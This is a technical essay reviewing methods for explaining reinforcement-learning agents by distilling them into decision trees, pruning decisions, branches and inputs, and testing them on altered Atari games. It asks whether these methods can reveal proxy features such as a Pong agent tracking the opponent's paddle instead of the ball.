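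Programs with 16 nodes outscored the networks they were copied from in simple control tasks and in the Atari games Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders. With 64 nodes, they matched or beat the network in six of eight Atari games. Kohler and colleagues call the results in the other two "comparable", although they report that no program of this size matched the network in Tennis. Among simulated robots, the programs could control HalfCheetah and Swimmer but not the two-legged Walker2d or the one-legged Hopper. In the Atari games, trees that tested only one feature at a time did not come close to the networks' scores, however many nodes they had.

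The Tennis failure came partly from having to fit two strategies into one tree, because the player changes sides of the net. Two 32-node programs, one for each side, did better together than a single 64-node program.

A larger follow-up, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025), had less favourable results. It distilled neural networks into about 40,000 policies of various kinds and sizes, including trees, linear rules and small networks. These policies almost always matched the original networks in simple control tasks, but on average they fell well short with simulated robots and in Atari games. The average includes very small policies, so it doesn't contradict the earlier results for the best trees, but it does mean that a short program with a high score is not always available. None exists for Walker2d,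 for example, and programs that fall over reveal little about how the network walks.

### Replacing the opponent with the ball

The Pong program that Kohler and colleagues printed scored 15.5 and has six conditional tests. Five use only the ball and the agent's own paddle. The sixth checks whether the opponent's paddle is above a certain height, and applies only when the ball is roughly in the opponent's half and the agent's paddle is not far above the ball. Taken literally, this rule moves the agent's paddle down when the opponent is high and up when the opponent is low. The SCoBot tree used the opponent's position differently, by comparing the heights of the two paddles.

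The edit replaced the opponent's height with the ball's height in that one test. The edited program did as well as before in normal Pong and no longer lost performance in LazyEnemy. The edit needed no retraining, whereas the SCoBot fix required training a new agent that couldn't see the opponent.

This edit is a well-controlled experiment on the program because the two versions differ in only one variable, so that variable must be responsible for the difference between their scores in LazyEnemy. The edit also shows that the opponent's height was unnecessary, since the ball's height can replace it at the same threshold.

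### What the edit leaves open about the network

The edit changed the program but not the network, so it did not test whether the network relies on the opponent. The program is only weak evidence about this.

One reason is that the fitting algorithm picks, at each node, the test that best separates the recorded actions. Kohler and colleagues put the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent at 99.9%, so a test on either will separate the actions about equally well, and small chance variations in the sample can determine which one the algorithm picks. The program could therefore test the opponent's height even if the network follows the ball. For the same reason, the five tests on the ball and the agent's paddle don't show that the network ignores the opponent in those situations.

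In the same paper, Kohler and colleagues applied INTERPRETER to a rule written by human experts for fertilising maize in a simulator. As they describe it, the rule applies fixed amounts of fertiliser (27, 35 and 54 units) at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The extracted program chose the same action every time, a fidelity of 100%, but its tests compare nitrogen with grain weight, growth stage and biomass as well as with the number of days since planting. Plants get heavier as the season goes on, so their weight can stand in for the date. The paper presents the program as an explanation of the experts' strategy, and an agronomist confirmed that the features it uses make sense, but it is wrong about which features matter in the experts' rule. The mismatch is visible because the original rule was known, whereas a neural network provides no such rule to compare the program with.

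Besides running the network in LazyEnemy, one can make the same substitution in its input if it takes object coordinates, replacing the opponent's height with the ball's. If this restores the network's score in LazyEnemy, the opponent's height caused the failure. One can also use the program to choose which states to test, varying the opponent's height only in those where the program reaches its test on the opponent.

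### Seaquest: a bad reward rather than a proxy

A second edit fixed a different kind of problem. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and picks up divers. According to the instruction manual, the aim is to rescue divers, but the game gives points for killing enemies and none for each diver saved. Neither the network nor the extracted program brought the divers to the surface.

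Kohler and colleagues added one rule at the top of a 32-node program. The rule sends the submarine up whenever the diver entry in the object list has a positive horizontal position. The share of games in which the agent saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

Only the Pong edit removed a proxy feature, though both edits look like corrections of a misaligned agent. The Pong program had the right goal, returning the ball, but it used a feature that stops working when the opponent behaves differently. This failure shows up in the ordinary score as soon as one changes the game. The Seaquest agent was already doing what it was rewarded for. No correlation between features had broken, and the edit improved something the score doesn't count.

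The remedies also differ. A new reward can fix the problem in Seaquest, and in HackAtari Delfosse and colleagues used a language model to write one that rewards the agent for rescuing divers. The reward was not the problem in Pong. In an extracted program, the practical sign of a bad reward is that the most important features leave out something the player is supposed to pursue. Those in the Seaquest program did not include the divers, and those in the Kangaroo program did not include the joey that the player is supposed to rescue.

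### Features that never vary in training

Masking a feature that is constant in training can hide the one that matters if it varies later. The masking looks harmless during training because a feature that never changes can't help a tree tell one training state from another. This risk is an inference from how the method works, and Kohler and colleagues didn't test it.

The network may depend on such a feature even though nothing in training reveals it. Suppose one unit of the network computes

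w·x + v·c + b,

where x contains the features that vary, c is the constant one, and w, v and b are learned. During training only the sum v·c + b matters. Each step of gradient descent changes v by c times as much as it changes b, so unless c is 0, the network learns a weight on c whenever it learns an offset. If c = 1, both numbers start at 0 and the task needs an offset of 2, training ends with v = 1 and b = 1. If c later becomes 0, the offset falls to 1 and the agent may act differently. By the definition used here, the network relies on c.

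The extracted program does not have this weakness because its thresholds already include the whole offset. It would keep working when the network failed, and reading it would not explain the failure.

Conversely, if somebody moves the ladders in Kangaroo, a good player has to look at where they are, which a program without the ladder coordinates can't do. We also can't tell from the program whether the network would adapt.

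The shields in Space Invaders may be a real case. They stay in place during normal play, so masking could well remove their horizontal positions. Yet when Blüml and colleagues shifted the shields three pixels to the right, the average score of DQN agents fell from 4,173 to 475. Those agents played from pixels and the experiment did not involve INTERPRETER, so the result shows only that agents can depend on something that never moved in training.

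An easy precaution would be to keep the list of masked features and vary each one in the original network's input. Features missing from the object list are harder to check. Kohler and colleagues mention that a list may omit things a player needs, such as the oxygen bar in Seaquest and the walls in Ms. Pac-Man.

### Simpler games that agents fail

In 2025, Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 32 variations of 17 Atari games, including LazyEnemy. They mainly used changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged, such as removing enemies, stopping traffic or recolouring an object. Earlier studies had mostly made games harder. The agents had trained only on the original games, and each played 30 episodes per version.

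To compare games with different scoring, the study measures the change in how far an agent is ahead of random play:

change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|.

M is the agent's score in the original game and R is the score of random play, while M′ and R′ are the same scores in the variation. A value of −100% means that the agent scores the same as random play in the variation. In Pong, random play scores about −20 in both versions, so the DQN agents' drop from 19 to −15 is a change of (5 − 39)/39, or about −87%.

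Every type of agent got worse overall on the variations. Among the agents that play from pixels, the IMPALA agents held up best and still averaged above expert humans there. But even they lost more than half their performance in 10 of the 15 games used for the comparison with people. Some of the scores are below.

| Game | Change to the game | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | All blocks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
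| Breakout | Paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Boxing | Agent's boxer red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Freeway | All cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite | Ice blocks aligned and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Seaquest | No enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
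| Star Gunner | Flying enemies stand still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

The two Breakout rows are the most informative about features. Changing the colour of the blocks made little difference, but changing the colour of the paddle and ball ruined most agents' performance, so those agents evidently depend on how the paddle and ball look. Star Gunner shows that agents can also benefit from an easier game.

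### Shortcut or missing skill

For the comparison with human players, Blüml and colleagues recruited well over a hundred people online. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 as a test, and then played the variation for 15. Human scores fell only in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and in Ms. Pac-Man, where it replaces the maze. In most of the other games, scores rose a lot.

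This control is valuable but imperfect. People always played the variation last and kept learning, while the agents' networks were frozen, so some of the human improvement may come from practice. The PPO agents also received the screen in greyscale, where a red boxer differs from the original only in brightness. A colour change that is trivial for a person could therefore make the boxer harder for the agent to pick out from the background.

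The bigger problem is that a game can be easier for people and still require a skill the agent had no reason to learn. In Kangaroo, agents earn most of their points by punching monkeys. Without monkeys, they would have to climb to the joey, and in Seaquest without enemies, they would have to rescue divers. A score of zero then reflects what the agents learned from the reward and need not involve a proxy feature.

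Training new agents on the variation is a good second control, and Delfosse and colleagues had done this in the original HackAtari paper, with shorter training. In Boxing with only one usable arm, PPO agents trained on the normal game scored 1.9, while those trained on the variation scored 82.2. The variation was clearly learnable, so the first group failed because of what they had learned. In Kangaroo without dangers and Donkey Kong without barrels, even agents trained on the variation from the start scored 0, while people scored 12,200 and 50,000 respectively. The algorithm apparently never found the first reward, so the ordinary agents' failure in these two variations is little evidence that they relied on shortcuts.

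Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The results for LazyEnemy and some of the colour changes support this, but the full set of variations supports a weaker claim, that agents' skills are tied closely to the exact game they trained on. Most of the variations also don't show which feature is responsible. In Frostbite, for instance, aligning the ice blocks changes their positions, their movement and the timing of every jump. An extracted program could suggest which of these to vary separately.

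Agents that work with objects instead of raw pixels did somewhat better. Colour changes barely affected them, but most gameplay changes still caused large drops in performance. SCoBots, the tree-based agents from the Pong experiments, had the smallest overall loss, at 20%, and lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. A readable policy can therefore be more robust than a network trained on pixels. It can still depend on features that stop working, but people can look for those features by reading the policy.

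### Newer methods and their tests

Three distillation papers from 2025 and 2026 present policies that are even simpler in some respects, but their main experiments all use the training conditions.

*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) reduces a policy to a linear rule. Its objective has a return term, which rewards actions that the original agent estimates to have high value, and a fidelity term, which penalises squared differences between the two policies' action probabilities. Unlike VIPER, the method works from a fixed set of recorded episodes and doesn't need to keep querying the original agent.

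Dispoto and colleagues' most striking result comes from an agent that trades a financial asset. In effect, the linear policy buys if the volume of the best current buy offers exceeds that of the best sell offers, and sells short if it is smaller. Without transaction costs, it made a profit reasonably close to the original agent's. They say that the agent "learned a simple imbalance rule", but their importance scores for the original agent were high for most of its many features. The other features may only repeat the same information, or the two volumes may suffice for most of the profit while the original agent uses much more. To find out, one could change only these two volumes in the original agent's input, or have it trade in a period when they no longer predict prices.

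*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) fits decision trees and linear models to the actions of trained agents. For Atari games, the inputs to these models are 16 numbers produced by a neural network. A typical test in a tree is whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, so a reader can't tell what the agent is looking at. Any proxy would be hidden inside these numbers. The paper's experiment with 50 people measured whether they could work out the tree's action, not whether the tree describes the agent.

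ReShap also reports a case where higher fidelity came with lower return. In a spacecraft-landing task, a decision tree agreed with a DQN agent in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of its return, while a logistic regression agreed in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4%. Qian and colleagues therefore treat return as the main measure and fidelity as secondary, but a model that earns twice the agent's return is clearly behaving differently from the agent. High fidelity can also be uninformative. One of their Ms. Pac-Man agents took the same action throughout, so every model matched it perfectly.

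Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, divide the space of possible states into cells and fit one linear rule in each. Each state belongs to the cell whose centre is nearest. The method adds cells where the simplified policy's actions are poor according to the original agent's value estimates. In a task where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, about six rules reached a return of 90.8, against 93.7 for the original network. In the spacecraft task, about 56 rules reached 154.8, against 161.8. For a two-legged walker, 117 rules reached only 226, against 313.

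Because there are only three rules for the car, a reader can follow the whole strategy. The car backs up the left slope, accelerates down, then pushes right all the way to the top. Deproost and colleagues point out that one could now try different starting positions or disturb the car as it moves, but they did not run these tests.

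## Removing decisions and branches while the score holds

Another way to simplify a policy is to stop it from choosing in some situations and check whether the agent's score holds. Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, conjectured that only a small share of an agent's decisions do better than a simple default, such as repeating the previous action. They ranked situations by how much the agent's choice matters and let the agent choose only in the top-ranked ones. The method treats the network as a black box, so it needs neither a list of objects nor an extracted program. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, instead start from an extracted tree and cut its least-used branches as long as the return stays above a minimum.

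Detecting proxy features was not the goal of either paper, so we have to infer from how the two methods work what they could reveal about these features.

### Replacing decisions at random

The ranking comes from software testing, where a technique called spectrum-based fault localisation helps programmers find bugs. They run a program on many tests, record which lines each test executes, and suspect the lines that turn up often in failed tests but rarely in successful ones. Pouget and colleagues apply this to an agent's decisions:

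1. The analyst picks a default action. In the main experiments it is to repeat the previous action.
2. The agent plays, but whenever it reaches a new state, the default replaces its decision with a fixed probability. This is 20% in Atari games and in MiniGrid, where the agent has to find the gap in a wall, and 40% in CartPole, where it balances a pole on a moving cart. If the agent comes back to the same state later in the run, the earlier draw still applies.
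3. The analyst marks the run as a pass or a fail. A CartPole run passes if the pole stays up for all 200 steps. In the other environments, a run passes if it reaches a certain score, which the researchers chose so that passes and fails were both common.
4. After many such runs (5,000 in MiniGrid and CartPole), each state has four counts. They give the number of runs that followed the policy there and passed, followed it and failed, took the default and passed, and took the default and failed. Runs that never visited the state don't count.

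An Atari screen rarely looks exactly the same twice, so the researchers shrink it to 18 by 14 grey cells and treat screens that look alike at this resolution as one state.

Several formulas can turn the four counts into a score. One of them, Tarantula, compares two shares. Let F be the share of failed runs in which the default replaced the policy's choice in this state, and P the same share among the runs that passed. The score is

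F / (F + P).

Suppose that 100 MiniGrid runs visit each of two states. In one the agent has to turn towards the gap, and in the other it is walking down a straight corridor. The numbers are invented:

| State | Policy, pass | Policy, fail | Default, pass | Default, fail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | 58 | 22 | 2 | 18 | 0.93 |
| Corridor | 48 | 32 | 12 | 8 | 0.50 |

At the turn, F is 18/40 = 0.45 and P is 2/60, or about 0.03. The default shows up far more often in failed runs, so the decision matters. In the corridor both shares are 0.2, because repeating the last step is what the policy would have done anyway. A score below 0.5 would mean that the default tends to do better than the policy. (In the paper's own notation the counts are the other way round, which taken literally would put the states where following the policy goes with failure at the top. The example treats the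 default action as the suspect, in line with the purpose of the ranking.)

The method ranks states by score. Without retraining, a pruned policy then follows the original in a chosen share of the top-ranked states and takes the default everywhere else, including in states not encountered during ranking. Pouget and colleagues raised the share until the pruned policy recovered 90% of the original's performance. In Atari games, they counted random play as zero performance. Their Pong agent scored 6.7 in episodes of 600 steps and random play scored −13.1, so a pruned policy had to reach about 4.7.

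### How much of the policy has to stay

The table shows how much of the original policy was still in use at that point, as a share of the states that came up during the ranking and as a share of the steps in play. The last two columns give the same figures when the states are in random order.

| Environment | States, ranked | Steps, ranked | States, random order | Steps, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
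| CartPole | 31% | 22% | 65% | 69% |
| Pong | 21% | 42% | 79% | 78% |
| MiniGrid | 49% | 76% | 99% | 98% |
| Breakout | 10% | 54% | 100% | 99% |
| Krull | 75% | 35% | 99% | 98% |
| Space Invaders | 30% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Seaquest | 48% | 92% | 94% | 91% |

The ranking clearly beats a random order in most environments, though the comparison slightly favors the ranking because Pouget and colleagues used four scoring formulas and reported whichever did best at each point.

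The share of states that keep the original policy can differ a lot from the share of steps that use it. In CartPole the pole is usually close to upright, and the decisions that matter come in the rarer states where it is about to fall. In Space Invaders, the agent spends nearly all its time in the remaining 30% of states, so the pruned policy is hardly simpler in practice. The same is true of most Atari games. In 13 of the 17 where the method reached the 90% mark, the pruned policy still needed the original policy's decisions on more than 80% of steps.

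In six other games (Alien, Bank Heist, Boxing, Chopper Command, Road Runner and Yars' Revenge), the pruned policy never recovered 90% of the original performance, even when it followed the original policy in every ranked state. The reason can be seen in Boxing, where three quarters of the states the agent visited had not come up during the ranking, so it mostly took default actions and recovered only 30%. This result comes from a failure of the state description, so it doesn't show that a Boxing agent needs all its decisions. Pouget and colleagues suggest ranking for longer, merging more states, or following the original policy in unranked states.

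The results also depend on the default action. When the default was a random action rather than a repeat of the previous one, the Pong agent needed its own policy on 96% of steps instead of 42%, and the CartPole agent on 61% instead of 22%. Three games (Berzerk, Qbert and River Raid) no longer reached 90%. Pouget and colleagues write that the choice of default does not affect their conclusions. This seems right for the claim that the ranking is better than a random order, but not for the number of decisions an agent needs. Repeating the previous action extends the policy's last choice, so if a Pong agent picks "up" and the default repeats it for ten more frames, one decision determines eleven actions.

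### When a decision matters, and what drives it

The ranking shows when an agent's choice matters, but not which feature drives the choice. In ordinary Pong, an agent that follows the ball and one that follows the opponent's paddle make nearly the same moves. Replacing those moves lowers both agents' scores by the same amount, so their rankings would be nearly the same.

The lower ranks of the list may be a better place to look for a flaw than the top. Pouget and colleagues compared a good CartPole policy, which earned the full 200 points, with one that earned 97 because they had stopped its training early. The two policies chose the same action about 80% of the time in the top 10% of states, compared with about 64% overall. The weaker policy had apparently learned the most important decisions first, so the two differed more further down the list. A proxy that doesn't lower the score in the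 crucial moments of training could likewise be in the lower ranks, which the pruned policy leaves out.

The ranking can miss a habit that the default action reproduces. Suppose an agent runs to the right wherever its goal is, as one did in the platform game CoinRun. If the default is to repeat the previous action, replacing one step to the right with another changes nothing, so these states score about 0.5 and rank low, while the jumps stay near the top. The pruned policy still runs to the right, but someone reading its top-ranked decisions would see an agent that jumps over obstacles and would learn nothing about where it is heading.

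Pouget and colleagues mention a related effect in CartPole. If the default were "move right", states with the pole leaning left would become more important than states with it leaning right, because moving right makes a left-leaning pole fall over. Importance is always relative to a default, so an analyst could rank the states twice, once with repetition as the default and once with random actions. Decisions that rank higher with random actions are the ones repetition could stand in for, and a constant run to the right should be among them. This would show only that running right matters, and the analyst would still have to move the goal to find out what the agent is running towards.

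The ranking can also miss details lost when the Atari screens are shrunk. Two situations that differ only in colour, or in a detail too small for the grid of 252 cells, count as one state. If the agent's action depends on that difference, the ranking averages over it.

Later methods compute the ranking differently. In *Causal policy ranking*, McNamee and Chockler (2021) score a decision by how much return the agent loses on average when a random action replaces it. In 20 small mazes with lava, policies pruned using this ranking did about as well as those pruned using fault localisation.

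Levin and Chockler (2024), in *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*, object that single states rarely matter much by themselves, since one correct turn may be worthless unless the agent also makes the next one. They run the agent many times with most of its decisions replaced and note which states it still controlled when it succeeded. They also run it with few decisions replaced and note which ones were missing when it failed. They then use principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find groups of states that tend to matter together, and rank each group based on the reward the agent gets when it controls only that group.

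In the Atari game Krull, one version of this clustered ranking recovered more of the reward than any other method when the same share of actions came from the agent. In Bowling, all three versions beat the single-state ranking when measured by states restored. Results elsewhere were mixed, and Levin and Chockler recommend trying several methods. Clusters might help reveal proxies, since a habit that spans many states could appear as a single group. But the output is still a set of states, and somebody has to work out what they have in common.

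### Cutting the least-used branches of a tree

In a decision tree the features are at least visible, because each branch begins with a test. Ringer and Tokic take networks from a public collection, turn them into trees of up to 1,024 leaves with the INTERPRETER method, and prune the trees. Their main algorithm rests on the assumption that branches the policy seldom uses contribute little to its performance:

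1. Run the tree and count how often it passes through each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least-visited nodes.
3. Run the smaller tree and measure its return.
4. If the return is above the floor, keep the change. If not, split the batch in half and try each half separately, so that only the nodes that really matter stay.
5. Merge any test whose two outcomes now lead to the same action, count the visits again and repeat.

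The floor moves. Let R be the return of the unpruned tree and R′ the return of the tree just before the current cut. The new tree must earn at least

min(max(R′ − Δ, Φ), Γ),

where Δ is the largest loss allowed in one step, Φ is the lowest return allowed at all, and Γ = R − Δ keeps the requirement from rising if a cut happens to improve the tree. For example, let R be 200, Δ 10 and Φ 140. The first cut must leave a return of at least 190. If it leaves 192, the next tree needs only 182, and so on down to 140. Each step looks harmless, but together they can cost 30% of the return.

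Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that some rarely visited nodes are crucial for the return, which is why the floor exists. In most of their environments, this algorithm did better than limiting the depth of the tree or cutting nodes where nearly all the recorded actions agree.

The table shows some of the steps for LunarLanderContinuous, a task in which a spacecraft has to land by adjusting its thrust.

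| Leaves | Average return | Share of the teacher's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83.2% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 52.4% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70.4% |

A tree with 32 leaves is short enough for a person to read in full, and it keeps most of the return. However, the return fell to about half the teacher's at 116 leaves, then rose by almost 70 points as the tree shrank further. Some of this may be noise, since the spread around these averages is between 91 and 164 points. But if the rise is real, the later cuts replaced bad behaviour with better behaviour, so the 32-leaf tree isn't a rougher version of the larger ones. The teacher may never have shown either behaviour.

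### A tree that outscored its teacher

In the simpler LunarLander task, where the agent only switches engines on and off, the extracted tree scored 233 before any pruning, while its teacher scored 149. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the teacher had overfitted and the simpler policy generalised better.

The tree is a flawed explanation of the teacher because it does not always act as the teacher does. The 84-point gap shows this without an action-by-action comparison. Two policies that choose the same action in every state they can reach have the same expected return, so policies with different expected returns must act differently in some state that both can reach.

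The gap may instead come from a mistake in measuring the teacher's score. Stable-Baselines3's *PPO Agent playing LunarLander-v2*, a public page for an agent with the same name, lists an average score of 233.56, almost exactly what the tree earned. For two other teachers, the paper's scores are close to the published ones. Stable-Baselines3's *SAC Agent playing LunarLanderContinuous-v2* lists 252 (262 in the paper), and its *SAC Agent playing MountainCarContinuous-v0* lists about 94, as in the paper. If Ringer and Tokic used these agents, something probably went wrong when they measured the LunarLander teacher. For instance, they may have sampled the network's actions from its probabilities, while the tree had learned the most likely ones. The tree would then differ from the teacher as they ran it, but could still faithfully copy the teacher as it normally plays. This seems more likely to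 me than overfitting, but comparing the two policies' actions would settle it.

A simplified policy that outscores the original may have dropped the proxy the analyst is looking for, as the rule on g did in the earlier worked example.

A floor on return cannot catch this, because it only rejects cuts that make the policy worse. *RICE* (2024) describes StateMask, a method with a stricter criterion, which trains a network to pick the steps at which a random action can replace the agent's own. The training objective minimises |η(π) − η(π̄)|, the absolute difference between the original return and the return with these replacements, so it penalises an improvement as much as an equal loss. This criterion is better for explaining an agent, although it still can't distinguish between two policies that get the same return in different ways.

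Pruning records could be useful even when a cut improves the score. Ringer and Tokic save every accepted edit with its measured effect, and in Acrobot, where a two-part arm has to swing upwards, some cuts raised the return above that of the unpruned tree. A cut that raises the return points to a branch where the tree had been acting badly. The tree may have copied the teacher incorrectly, or the teacher may have a real weakness, possibly reliance on a proxy. Running the teacher in the states that used to reach the branch would show which.

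### What a guarantee on return leaves out

Accepting edits by return has a bigger problem than measurement noise. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) addresses problems with a complete mathematical model, so a tree's return can be computed instead of estimated from trial runs. The tool starts from an optimal policy and searches for a small tree whose value is guaranteed to be within ε of the optimum. Besides pruning, it drops states the policy never reaches and states where the choice makes no difference.

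In one example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and it slides south 10% of the time. An exact tree for the optimal policy has 33 nodes. The tool reduces it to 21 nodes without loss and to five with ε = 0.001. The five-node tree sends the robot up to the top edge, then right, then down. This policy is easy to remember and nearly optimal, but the robot can slide into an obstacle on the way up, a risk the optimal policy avoids.

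Larger tolerances remove more of the policy. Kinská and colleagues also simplified a policy for two stations that share a communication line. At ε = 10⁻⁶ the tree has five nodes, including a branch for collisions between messages, but at ε = 0.01 it has three and no collision branch. At ε = 0.01, 18 of their 38 benchmarks needed only one node, so the policy takes one fixed action wherever it is available and a random one elsewhere.

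A single-node tree contains no tests, so it can't reveal a proxy or any other feature, even if the original policy used some. In one of the benchmarks, a protocol that passes tokens between processes, every schedule succeeds with probability 1. An earlier version of the tool needed 1,317 nodes to represent one policy for this benchmark, and the new version needs none. The original policy did test features to choose its actions, but those choices had no effect on whether it succeeded.

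In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) explain an agent's behaviour and its outcomes separately, calculating each feature's influence on both. Accepting edits based on return tests only outcomes. Reliance on a proxy concerns behaviour, and a feature may influence actions that don't affect the return in training but matter a lot once the environment changes.

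### Why the telling branches go first

Pruning by visit counts is also biased towards proxies. Suppose again that g and p agree in 99% of training states, but this time the original policy correctly follows g. Recognising g takes several tests, so the extracted tree begins with p, which gives the right action 99% of the time, and handles the exceptions in two extra branches, one for each way the features can disagree. The policy visits each of these branches in about 0.5% of states, which makes them the least-used parts of the tree, so pruning starts there. Removing both lowers the return from 1.00 to 0.99, which a floor with a 1% tolerance allows. The pruned tree now acts on p alone, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the original policy did too.

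The opposite mistake is also possible. If a policy follows g in general and p only in some unusual situation, pruning removes the branch that tests p, and the remaining tree looks sound.

Such branches are rare because training seldom penalises the proxy, which is also why an agent can learn it. If the score floor allows a loss of a few per cent, simplification can therefore remove most of the evidence.

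One remedy is to rank states by how much the choice of action matters there instead of by how often the agent reaches them. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) does this for safety. For each action in a state, the method computes the highest achievable probability of staying safe after taking that action. The state's importance is the difference between the probabilities for the best and worst actions, so a state can rank first even if the agent almost never reaches it. The paper uses this ranking to decide where to test a policy, but it could also be used to protect branches from pruning. The method requires a model of the environment, and the ranking will not expose a proxy that fails only in a new setting unless the model covers that setting.

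Another option is to accept a cut only if it changes none of the policy's actions. This would have kept both branches in the example, because the tree without them acts differently in 1% of states. It isn't enough when the features always occur together in the states the policy can reach. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained several networks to copy the same expert and used a model checker to find those that behaved identically in every state they could reach. Some of these networks still differed in which inputs they were most sensitive to, though sensitivity to small changes is only a rough sign of reliance.

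A list of the removed branches would be more useful than the pruned tree alone. Each branch specifies a set of unusual states. An analyst could run the original network in those states and vary one feature at a time, starting with the branches that pruning removed first.

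## Removing inputs: sparse networks and the smallest sufficient observation

An analyst can also remove variables from a policy's observations. If a new agent trained without a variable still scores well, the task doesn't require that variable, but the original agent may still have relied on it. To find out whether it did, the analyst has to change the original agent's input and leave its network as it is.

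### Iterative magnitude pruning

Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021), in *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed inputs indirectly, by deleting connections inside the network. Each connection has a weight, the number by which it multiplies the signal passing through it. Their method, iterative magnitude pruning, comes from research on very sparse networks that can learn as well as the large networks they came from:

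1. Give the network random initial weights and train the agent, keeping the version with the highest return.
2. Delete the 20% of weights closest to zero, counting all layers together.
3. Reset the remaining weights to their initial values.
4. Train the smaller network from the start, and repeat.

About 11% of the weights remain after ten rounds of pruning and 1% after twenty. The mask lists the remaining connections. If it includes none from a given input to the first layer, that input can no longer affect the agent.

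A sparse network might learn well because of its mask or because of the initial weights it kept. Vischer and colleagues separated these explanations with three control conditions:

| Condition | Connections kept | Initial weights | Share deleted in each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Chosen by pruning | Original | Same |
| Shuffled weights | Chosen by pruning | Shuffled within each layer | Same |
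| Shuffled mask and weights | Shuffled within each layer | Shuffled within each layer | Same |
| Random network | Random | New random values | Not preserved |

In fully connected networks, shuffling the weights usually made little difference. When the mask was shuffled too, performance fell at much lower levels of pruning. Most of the benefit therefore came from the mask. (In convolutional networks the initial weights mattered more.)

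### Which inputs survived

One of the tasks was a maze of 10 by 20 cells with coins, poison and two enemies that patrol gaps in the walls. The agent observed 1,200 zeros and ones, which formed a separate map for each type of object. On the enemy maps, pruning deleted only cells that the enemies can't enter.

The masks for MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games, were just as easy to interpret. In SpaceInvaders, the mask kept the inputs for enemy bullets only at one step away from the agent, which is early enough to dodge. Freeway has separate maps for cars of different speeds, and pruning removed most of the map for the slowest cars, leaving the cells the agent needs to react in time. In Breakout, pruning removed the bottom row of the ball's map, because the game is over when the ball gets there.

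The result for the enemy cells follows from how networks learn. Training changes a first-layer weight only when its input isn't zero, and the input for a cell that no enemy enters is always zero. The weights for that cell keep their small random values while others grow, so pruning eventually removes them. But the unpruned network still has those weights, so it might react if an enemy appeared in such a cell, much as a network can depend on the constant features that INTERPRETER masks.

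Pruning also removed inputs that look important. In Cart-Pole, it removed the cart's position and velocity and kept only the pole's angle and angular velocity. In Acrobot, it kept only the angular velocities of the arm's two parts. A simulated walker reached full performance with 11 of its 22 inputs.

Vischer and colleagues then trained dense networks, with no connections deleted, on only the surviving inputs. In the maze, such a network learned as fast as one given every input, and agents learned Cart-Pole and Acrobot from two inputs each. These results are good evidence that the surviving inputs suffice, because they don't depend on the sparse network's other properties.

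However, which inputs survive pruning depends on the initial weights. The popular Kaiming scheme scales a layer's initial weights in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs the layer receives. Cart-Pole has four inputs, so if the next layer receives 128, the input layer's weights start about √(128/4) ≈ 5.7 times as large as the next layer's, and pruning tends to keep them. When Vischer and colleagues divided the input layer's initial weights by ten, pruning reliably left only the two sufficient inputs within a few rounds. When they divided by much more, pruning removed too many inputs. In the maze, which has 1,200 inputs, the input layer's weights start smaller than the next layer's, which probably explains part of the heavy pruning there.

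The size of a weight also depends on the units of its input. If a position is in millimetres instead of metres, a weight a thousand times smaller has the same effect. A small weight therefore does not always mean that the input is unimportant.

### Why the mask says little about the first agent

The first round produces an ordinary trained agent, which is the original policy if that is the agent we want to explain. Each later round trains a new policy from the initial weights, and the procedure never compares its actions with the first agent's. Once an input is removed, the next network learns to act without it.

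Similarly, retraining SCoBots without the opponent's paddle didn't show what the earlier agents relied on. When two inputs are correlated, the random initial weights may determine which one remains after pruning, so the result may vary between training runs.

The Cart-Pole experiment shows that an agent can balance the pole without knowing where the cart is, but the first agent may still have used the cart's position. The two-input agent may also be less capable than its score suggests. In the standard version of the task, an episode ends if the cart leaves its track, and an agent that can't observe the cart's position might drift off in episodes longer than those it trained on.

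The coins in the maze are in the same places in every episode, so an agent that always takes the same route can tell from its own position which coins it has already collected. Pruning removed less of the map of the agent's position than of any other map. This fits this explanation, but any agent in a maze needs to know where it is. Vischer and colleagues did not test what happens when the agent has to leave its usual route.

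### Policy confounding

Suau and colleagues explain formally why an agent needs fewer variables along its usual path. They describe a state s as a set of variables, and a representation Φ(s) as the subset that the agent uses. A representation is Markov if, in every state, the variables it keeps and the agent's action determine the reward and the probability of each possible next representation. It is π-Markov if this holds in the states that policy π visits, for the actions that π takes there.

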